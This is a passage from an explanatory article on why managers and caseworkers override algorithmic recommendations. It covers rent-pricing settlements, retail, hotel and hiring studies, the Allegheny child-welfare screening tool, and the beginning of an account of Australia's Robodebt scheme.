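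The reply also depends on the recommendation being a market rent, which the department disputed in its lawsuit. An owner may insist on a high rent for its own building, but antitrust law bars it from agreeing on rents with competitors. The department said that the guardrails tended to push rents above the level a competitive market would produce. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman said that the company's past use of confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). The settlement didn't resolve that disagreement.

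### Freedom to override after the settlements

A federal judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. Its terms, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), deal directly with overrides:

- RealPage may not offer software that prevents, discourages or impedes a user from rejecting a recommended rent.
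- It may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so, and it may not reward its own employees for persuading them.
- Auto-accept may operate only within limits that the customer has set individually.
- Customers must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they can rise above the ceiling.

The terms last seven years, though the department can end them after four, and a monitor will check compliance for at least the first three.

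These rules restrain RealPage, but they give a site manager little protection from an employer or an owner. The settlement expressly allows employers and owners to record in RealPage's software when a rent is rejected or overridden. These records have legitimate uses, such as checking whether a manager's overrides tend to be right, but an owner could also use them to question every override. The department said that the ban on rewards would promote "landlords' independent decision making", but a landlord can make decisions independently of RealPage and still give its own staff no discretion.

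The department lists eleven terms in its settlement with Willow Bridge, filed in July 2026, and again none protects an employee who overrides a recommended rent. The terms mainly restrict the company's use of competitors' data and its choice of software. Willow Bridge also has its own pricing software, RaMI. The override rules in the RealPage settlement apply only to RealPage's products, so they won't cover any buildings Willow Bridge moves to RaMI.

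Other landlords have paid to end lawsuits by renters. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that in October 2026 a Tennessee court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies, which deny wrongdoing. The renters' claims against RealPage continue. Some landlords may avoid disputes over overrides by giving up the software. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, agreed in a settlement with several states not to use RealPage to set rents. Its site managers will no longer receive RealPage's recommendations, but they may still have to explain to an owner why a rent is lower than expected.

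## Hotel, retail and hiring managers who override recommendations

Property managers may have to explain their overrides to an owner, but many other managers override recommendations with little sign that anyone blames them for it. Hotel managers leave recommended room rates unused for weeks, managers at fashion retailers cut prices that software would not have cut, and recruiters hire people who scored poorly on a test.

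Managers may override a recommendation because they have information that the software lacks, or because they care about a consequence it leaves out, such as a quarrel with an employee over a low rating. They may also want to protect their right to decide. Lack of time and old habits also contribute, and in some of these workplaces they seem to matter most.

### Distrust or a defence of autonomy

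A threat to professional autonomy is the prospect that a person will lose some of their recognised right to decide if they follow recommendations. An override defends autonomy if the person would have followed the recommendation had that right been safe, even with the same belief about the recommendation. By this definition, the hypothetical hotel manager who agreed that five housekeepers were enough but brought in seven was defending autonomy, whereas one who thought five were too few was acting on distrust, however much they also resented the software.

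Researchers use the broader term "professional identity threat" for changes at work that undermine people's sense of who they are as professionals. A manager can feel this threat and still follow every recommendation.

Records of overrides don't reveal which motive a manager had, but changes at work should affect the two differently:

| Change | Managers who distrust the recommendations | Managers who are defending their autonomy |
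|---|---|---|
| Managers see good evidence that the recommendations are accurate | Override less | Override as much as before, perhaps more |
| The employer guarantees that managers will keep the final say | Override as much as before | Override less |
| A recommendation matches what the manager had already decided | Follow it | May still change it a little |
| Nobody can see who followed and who overrode | Override as much as before | Override less |

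The results of overrides are weaker evidence of why managers make them. Bad results suggest that the managers didn't know better than the software, but a manager who wrongly distrusts the software can do as much damage as one who is protecting a job.

### Room rates that nobody got round to changing

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine European hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city. The hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and bought price recommendations from an independent company whose software tracked bookings, weather, local events and competitors' rates. The data cover about 14 months and almost 6 million price observations.

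The recommended price for a particular room and night changed about once a week. Managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When they did change it, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time. (That figure covers cases in which the old price had also matched the recommendation. Across all the data it was 67%.)

So a large part of what looks like overriding was probably inaction. Managers had a less than 1% chance of changing the price on a given day if the recommendation hadn't moved since their last change, but an over 11% chance if it had moved by more than 10%. They also copied these large changes more faithfully, 95% of the time. Managers who distrusted the software would more likely have rejected its most extreme recommendations.

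Garcia and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of paying attention. Accepting a recommendation took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and working out a figure. In their model, a manager leaves the price unchanged when it isn't worth reviewing, accepts the recommendation when the price is worth reviewing but not recalculating, and sets a different price only when recalculating is worth the effort.

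The software company doesn't bear those costs and advertises its customers' revenue gains, so it has a reason to exaggerate the price changes it recommends to get busy managers to act more often. When managers set their own prices, they moved them by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, which suggests they expected some exaggeration. Managers were more likely to set their own price when they disagreed with the software. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstated price changes by about 20%, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 5% to 50%.

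Copying an exaggerated recommendation can still be sensible. Suppose a room costs €100 and the software's data support a price of €120. Exaggerating the €20 increase by 20% produces a recommendation of €124. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the error, so leaving the price at €100 gives a loss of 20² = 400 units, while copying €124 gives a loss of 4² = 16. A manager who is sure that €124 is too high can therefore still avoid 96% of the loss by accepting it.

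Garcia and colleagues inferred the exaggeration from prices, without access to the algorithm. A manager who makes only part of a recommended price change might instead be worried about annoying guests, or might want to keep some control over pricing. But managers anxious to defend their role would be unlikely to have copied the software's recommendations so often.

The managers seem to have had useful knowledge of their own but seldom took the time to apply it. By the model's estimate, their decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced those losses by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about four-fifths of that gain would have come from changing prices more often.

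### Old habits at Zara

Inattention is a weaker explanation at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, where managers set hundreds of clearance prices every week. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommended these prices to each country's manager. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara tied managers' pay to the revenue they generated, so it expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to.

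In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops. In franchise countries, where another company owned the shops and made the final decision, they followed 46.4%. Most overrides made the clothes cheaper. The median recommendation was no change in price, while the managers' median decision was a cut of almost 20%.

Before the software arrived, managers cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They also merged groups of products at a single price to have fewer prices to set. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found signs of both habits in the overrides. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock would last.

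The first habit could cost managers money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and would sell 80 of them at €50, or 95 at €40. The higher price brings in €4,000 and the lower one €3,800, so a manager paid on revenue should choose €50 and accept 20 unsold coats. But the software's main screen, laid out like the old reports, prominently displayed stock and speed of sales, so managers could see the unsold coats more easily than the extra €200.

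Pay doesn't explain these overrides, because it rewarded the same outcome that the software was designed to maximise. Some managers may have lost standing if they ended a sale with full stockrooms, and others may have doubted the forecast. The price records can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at regular prices, which had no detectable effect on adherence. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the shops. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca believe the comparison with the previous year made the number easier to understand, but it may also have worked as a target to beat.

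Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed the most. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because unusually low and high rates tend to move back towards the average, but it wouldn't produce the overall rise. The comparison between the two kinds of country is imperfect, however, because Zara changed every manager's screen at once and the managers of its own shops had helped to shape the changes.

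Professional pride may explain some overrides. With each additional price to set within a product range, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override, whereas franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Managers of Zara's own shops all worked at the Spanish headquarters, where colleagues could compare them, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that they may have felt a need to prove themselves when the task got harder. However, the habit of merging prices would have had the same effect, and the researchers did not measure how the managers felt.

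### Whether the managers knew better

A company can measure the value of its managers' overrides by cancelling some of the overrides at random. Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, did this in two experiments that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Zalando's software sets prices by default, and managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can override it with deeper discounts. In the first experiment, the managers didn't know that the company was blocking some of their overrides.

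That experiment covered about 33,000 products and only the half of the overrides that looked worst on a forecast of profit margins. Blocking the discounts raised prices by 30% and reduced the number of items sold by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. Profit can rise despite such a large drop in sales when margins are thin. If an item costs the company €20 and 100 people buy it at €21, the profit is €100. At €27.30, the profit is about €256 even if only 35 people buy it.

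The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their quality. Revenue fell by 38% on the products that managers had tried to discount, with no clear overall change in profit. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though that increase could be due to chance.

Some of Zalando's managers therefore improved on the software. They may have spotted a change in fashion before it appeared in the sales data. They could also exceed the safety limits that stopped the algorithm from changing prices too abruptly, so a good override didn't always require better information. They were at a disadvantage because they set one discount for every country, while the software could set a different one in each. In interviews, managers also said they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't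 see how it worked. Judging by the profit figures, this distrust seems to have been justified only some of the time.

Recruiters' overrides look worse on average. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that were filling low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and recruiters could choose whether to consider the rating. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was a useful gain because half of the workers in these jobs left within about 99 days.

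Hoffman and colleagues measured how often each recruiter went against the test. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. Hiring the yellow applicant over the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The maximum is six, from hiring both yellows over all three greens, so the recruiter's exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

The average override rate was 22%. Recruiters whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with recruiters at the same site. At firms that recorded output per hour, these hires were no more productive, so recruiters don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

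Recruiters sometimes passed over an applicant and hired them in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 12–14% longer than the red applicant. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

The main gap in the data is that they include hires but not job offers. If the two remaining greens in the example had turned the job down, the recruiter would have had an exception rate of 33% despite following the test. But Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where recruiters would have run out of greens less often.

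Better information is therefore a poor explanation for the typical recruiter's overrides, as it was for most bail judges'. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters were biased or mistaken, but can't say which. Incentives may have contributed, because recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so someone else had to cope when a new worker left after a month. Overrides meant to prove that interviews still mattered would look much the same in the data.

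### Ratings that managers didn't want to give

Managers have an incentive to override recommendations in performance reviews because they have to keep working with the people they rate. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers each assessed a fictional employee with the help of an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one.

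Their reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed. No real employee would be upset by the rating, so the worry might be stronger at work, but real managers may have superiors who question generous ratings.

Lin and colleagues found that letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more likely to use a low rating. Of the managers who could instead change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, 63% used the low rating. UNSW Business School attributes the increased use to managers' feeling that they understood the algorithm's reasoning, not to their sense of autonomy.

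Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to testing the autonomy explanation directly, and its result counts against that explanation. Being allowed to change the score should have reassured managers who wanted to make the final decision. But the experiment put nobody's job or authority at risk, so it is weak evidence about managers who expect software to take over their decisions.

The experiment also shows how an incentive can lead managers to distrust a rating. Managers accepted high ratings without question and asked how the algorithm worked only when the rating was low. A manager who dreads discussing a low score with an employee may come to sincerely doubt the score. The adjustable weights may also have succeeded because managers used them to find a calculation that was kinder to the employee.

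### Seeing how a recommendation works

At Tapestry, the American company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, the staff who decided how many of each product to send to each shop were less willing to follow an algorithm when they could see how it worked. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment comparing their use of two models, followed by interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions.

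Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that half of the decisions came with a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with one from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Staff accepted more recommendations from the second model, though they couldn't follow how it produced them.

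A simple model is easy to dispute. If a shop sold 10, 12 and 20 bags in the last three weeks, and the model weights those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%, it recommends about 16. An employee who remembers a local festival in the third week may decide that 16 is too many. The employee may be right, but it is also easy to find a story that supports a number they already had in mind. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

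Staff also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the model's appeal came from being hard to question and how much came from the colleagues' involvement. Some employees may also have reasoned that a model that accounts for holidays is better than one that doesn't.

If staff had mainly been defending their right to decide, they should have resisted the complex model at least as strongly, since it left them less to contribute. But their colleagues had helped build the tool, so staff may not have seen it as an outsider's attempt to take over.

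Understanding how a recommendation was calculated seems to have made managers in the appraisal experiment more likely to use it, and staff at Tapestry less likely to. This may be because the managers could correct the calculation and then use the result. As far as the published accounts show, Tapestry's staff could examine the simple model's rule but not change it, so when they objected to it, they overrode the recommendation. Nobody has yet tested both arrangements in the same workplace.

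### Managers whose role is at risk

Hotel managers have more reason than most to worry about their autonomy, because software now does much of the work that used to define their job, such as scheduling housekeeping and allocating staff. *Are hotel managers becoming obsolete in the age of AI?* (Gould, 2025) reports on a study of this software by Brana Jianu and Mark Ashton of the University of Surrey and Peter Lugosi of Oxford Brookes University. They asked 22 hotel managers and academic experts open-ended questions and refined the answers over several rounds. Jianu argues that managers will have to become coaches instead of controllers.

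The study is evidence that people who know the industry expect the manager's role to change, but it records their opinions, not how often managers override recommendations. Some managers may be glad to hand over the roster. Others may regret the change but still accept every recommended shift, in which case they would feel a threat to their professional identity without defending their autonomy.

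A column in 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, *Human-Out-of-the-Loop, or Human-Out-of-the-Job?* (2026), describes a hotel where a new pricing system had raised revenue. Security cameras reportedly caught the manager responsible for prices coming back at night to tamper with the system's data, so that human decisions would look better by comparison. If the story is true, distrust is an unlikely motive, since a manager who thought the system was bad could have left it to fail. But the columnist heard the story from an unnamed client, and it may be exaggerated.

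People who can't override recommendations can also tamper in this way. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied loan consultants after an AI system took over their loan decisions. An adherence rate would be meaningless for staff in that position, because they can't reject a recommendation. They can resist only in other ways, such as changing the information they enter about a customer.

A hotel group whose managers can still override its pricing software could test the autonomy explanation fairly cheaply. It could promise a random half of its managers that they would keep the final say over prices for the next three years, however often they followed the software, and ask all the managers before and after the trial how accurate they thought the software was. If the managers with the promise overrode less and their opinion of the software hadn't changed, the others had probably been overriding partly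 to protect their role.

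## Child-abuse call screeners and their supervisors in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tells its child-abuse hotline staff that they, not the software, decide which families to investigate. Even so, some felt that overriding the software too often would count against them.

The county introduced the software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. It applies to reports that mainly concern neglect, since state law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it. A call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides.

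### How a score becomes a default

The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as an estimate of how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The tool uses records of earlier reports, court cases, jail time and other contact with public services for everyone named in the report. It scores each child in the home but displays only the highest score.

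Removal from the home is a proxy for harm, since a child can be harmed without the case reaching a judge. Allegheny County's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

Very high and very low scores set a default decision. In April 2024, the department gave the cut-offs below. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the approval rules.

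| Report | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 18–20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve it |
| Score of 1–12, all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Don't investigate | No special approval needed |
| Any other | The number | None | Not applicable |

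The first version, which ran until November 2018, had no low-risk default. It labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's removal score was 18 or more. Staff had to investigate these reports unless a supervisor overrode the label and documented the reasons. That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.

### What staff knew and believed

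In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues give the most detailed account of how staff used the tool. They visited the office in July 2021 and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. The participants were volunteers from a single office, so the study is better evidence of which pressures existed than of how common they were.

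Screeners had information that the tool lacked. They could ask callers what had happened and judge why they were calling. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted a father's record, although the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the tool gave a low score because it had no information about a visiting relative who was a cause for concern, and staff decided to investigate. Since 2018 the tool has used broad categories of allegation, such as neglect, but it can't weigh the details.

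Most of the staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county had deliberately told them little, fearing they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. One screener compared using the tool to religious faith. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the data.

Their guesses about the tool were often right. They believed, correctly, that earlier reports raised the score, and they worried about parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other. They also thought that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did, but adding children lowered it.

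Some of their objections had nothing to do with accuracy. Like a leasing agent, a screener could accept the prediction and still object to acting on it, because screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now and the tool predicted outcomes over the next two years. One supervisor said that a teenager who skipped school could get a high score because of old records, although missing school didn't put the teenager in danger.

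Not everyone distrusted the score, and all four supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure. One screener thought it might correct for personal bias about things like a dirty house. But several staff found mid-range scores confusing and generally ignored them.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same habit in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They noticed extreme scores, disregarded middling ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to algorithms, which counts against the idea that these caseworkers were mainly defending their autonomy.

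### Pressure not to disagree too often

Staff in Allegheny learned what management expected partly from monthly meetings, where an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk default. Some staff had attended these meetings, and others had only heard about them. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff sensed that they had exceeded one in some months. Coordinators at naviHealth, by contrast, had a numerical target.

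Some screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One supervisor described helping screeners who doubted a high-risk label and asked whether they had to send the family for investigation. The supervisor was concerned about being "accused of not using the tool".

One screener had said that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while the researchers were watching, the screener saw a high score and switched from dismissing a report to investigating it. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the default.

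Disagreeing also took time. Staff had to write out their reasons for overriding a high-risk default, a requirement the tool's designers had intended to prompt reflection. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff stopped sending comments.

Agreeing with the score also drew complaints from caseworkers, who had to investigate families that didn't seem to need it. Supervisors found these decisions hard to justify because caseworkers never saw the score. One supervisor dismissed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers.

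The staff described scrutiny and awkward conversations, but did not describe losing pay or being dismissed. Their accounts are also consistent with other reasons for following the tool, such as being in a hurry or wanting to avoid paperwork.

Staff found ways to work around the tool. They bet on what the score would be, discussed surprising results with colleagues, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One worker was careful about entering allegations that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. The county had feared this kind of manipulation. An adherence rate would not show it, because a worker who lowers the score before seeing it then has no reason to override it.

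### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For its first 17 months, until December 2017, the tool sometimes read parts of a family's history as zero, which made some scores wrong. To see what staff did with the mistaken scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistakes, so the rate for correctly labelled reports must have been above 66%.

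Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The top range of displayed scores was the only one in which they were clearly less likely to investigate reports that should have scored lower.

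The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, but to only 15% of the others. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so the displayed number can't have influenced them directly.

Staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could still look up the family's real history, and may have focused more on that. Either way, they avoided many of the tool's mistakes. The recalculated scores may make staff look slightly better than they were, because some were based on details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was.

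The 57% doesn't measure automation bias either, because a report that should have scored 16 instead of 18 might still deserve an investigation, and staff might have investigated it without any label.

Before the tool was introduced, staff already investigated 58% of reports whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so the tool may have changed the decision in only about 13 of every 100 such reports. That change could have come from the information in the score or from pressure to follow the default, because Allegheny, unlike Kentucky, introduced the two together. Comparing reports just below and just above the cut-off of 18 would help to separate these effects.

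### How staff could feel pressure and still catch errors

Staff described pressure about dismissing high-risk reports, but they were best at correcting scores that were too low. Those were also the easiest scores to disagree with, because in 2016 and 2017 a screener who thought a score was too low could recommend an investigation without overriding any default.

Pressure can also change some decisions without changing most of them. Suppose a supervisor thinks 40 of 100 high-risk reports don't need an investigation, but dismisses only 30 because someone is counting overrides. Override records would show those 30, but an interview might be the only way to learn that the supervisor also approved ten investigations they thought unnecessary.

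De-Arteaga and colleagues' data end in 2017, while the interviews took place in 2021, when staff believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had. By then, at least four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that experience of judging reports without the tool helped staff catch errors, and wondered whether newer workers would do as well. Override rates for the years in between would help show whether the pressure or the loss of experience had made a difference.

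### What the supervisor's approval changes

In the tool's early years, supervisors used their power to override it, dismissing about a fifth to a third of mandatory reports, depending on how researchers counted. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34% of reports, based on the labels that staff actually saw. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives 21%, based on counts of children and corrected scores.

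The approval requirement adds a default, a written explanation and a record that the analytics team can count, but not a second reader, because a supervisor already decides every report. These additions make it harder for the supervisor to dismiss a high-risk report, even when the supervisor and the screener agree that the family should be left alone.

A supervisor's approval may protect the screener from some of the blame if a child is harmed after an override, because the supervisor also signed the decision. This is an inference from how the process works; the screeners didn't describe it that way. Approval can also bring in more opinions, since supervisors often discussed difficult reports with each other.

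But the supervisor usually hasn't heard the call and relies on the screener's report. If screeners expect supervisors to want agreement with the tool, they may recommend an investigation and keep their doubts to themselves, which is more or less what the screener who switched after seeing a high score did. The supervisor would then see a recommendation that matched the score, with no sign that the screener had disagreed.

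The requirement also makes it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one. The county may reasonably want that, because missing a child in danger can be disastrous. But an investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family that has done nothing wrong, and that family takes no part in the supervisor's discussion with the analytics team.

### Racial disparities

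Cheng and colleagues compared staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every report scoring 15 or more. They found that staff investigated reports about Black and white children at more similar rates than the county would have under that rule.

After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The gap is the difference between the two investigation rates, in percentage points.

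| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Corrected gap | Gap first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The main result held up, but the comparison is not quite even because, in the corrected data, the automatic rule would have investigated about 59% of these children, whereas staff investigated about 47%. Cheng and colleagues had tried other cut-offs on the original data and found a smaller gap with staff than with the tool alone at all of them, although the tool's gap was among its largest at the cut-off of 15.

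The correction reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

Staff seem to have narrowed the racial gap largely without trying to. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had used a lot of public services, so they discounted those scores. Black families tend to have more records of using these services. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Some screeners, however, did deliberately allow for racial bias in who gets reported.

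The newest evaluation, published by Rittenhouse and colleagues in July 2026, compared staff before and after they had the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. The tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool, though they published their methods in detail.

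Their result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, since staff using the tool could produce a smaller gap than either staff or the tool alone. The size of the improvement over staff alone is less certain. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show the gap falling by only 0.7 points, but these figures cover fewer years, count children instead of reports, and don't adjust for changes in the kinds of reports received.

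The improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was mostly among high-risk reports, where the default applied. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that investigations of these reports rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. So the gap may have narrowed partly because staff, under some pressure to follow the default, investigated more white families. Among other reports, staff narrowed the gap by disagreeing with the tool.

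Access to a risk score, like a default, can reduce racial disparities. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a score reduced disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

### The county's view of staff discretion

The county introduced the tool to identify more children at risk, spare families needless investigations and make decisions more consistent. The department says that before the tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. It also says that staff always have discretion and that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

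In its 2024 review of the research, the department acknowledged that some screeners had felt pressured to follow the tool. It also cited the period of mistaken scores as evidence that staff didn't rely on it too heavily. That evidence was more than six years old by then and predated the period in which staff said they had become less willing to disagree.

The county still uses the tool and describes it as support for professional judgement. In 2024 the department planned to train new staff in how it works, try showing several scores instead of one, and give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improved decisions and which made them worse. The feedback could relieve some of the pressure if it showed staff when they had been right to disagree, but if it mostly explained why the score had been correct, it would resemble the replies that had already led some of them to stop commenting.

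## Officials who kept Australia's Robodebt scheme running

The software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data. The scheme is still relevant here because managers approved and defended the debts the software calculated, even though lawyers, tribunal members and front-line staff had warned that the calculation was unsound.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, ran the automated debt recovery scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents, so what officials knew is unusually well documented. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report, and Self Employed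 Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces later passages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) re-examined six people's conduct and rejected some of the earlier conclusions.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

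Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$500 of income in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the apparent overpayment would be A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the person would face a debt of A$2,860 despite owing nothing.

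The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns A$500 every fortnight. A researcher who advised the Royal Commission explained in Austaxpolicy that it is likely to be wrong for students, because their academic year doesn't match the tax year.

DHS had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, more than 14 times the old rate, and recipients had to disprove the figures. If they didn't reply, DHS used the average. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have foreseen that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, it had raised such debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

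No official had to approve each debt. The approvals that mattered were the decisions to start the scheme and to keep it running.

### The legal warnings

| When | Advice | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's own lawyers said averaging might conflict with social security law. | DHS told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but left this out of the Cabinet proposal. |
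| Early 2017 | A DSS lawyer said averaging was permissible "as a last resort". | DSS gave this advice to the Ombudsman. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm said in a draft that averaging was not permissible. | DSS neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said averaging could not prove the debt in a court case. | DHS recalculated that debt to try to end the case, and sought the Solicitor-General's advice. |
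| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed that averages alone could not prove a debt. | The government settled a second case and, in November, stopped raising debts solely from averages. |

The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed its 2014 legal advice to DHS at the time. But DHS officials knew the advice's conclusion by February 2015, when they repeated it to the ministers.

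### A Cabinet proposal that left out averaging

Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the officials' minute on 20 February 2015. He agreed that the two departments should develop the idea and work on the legal changes it needed.

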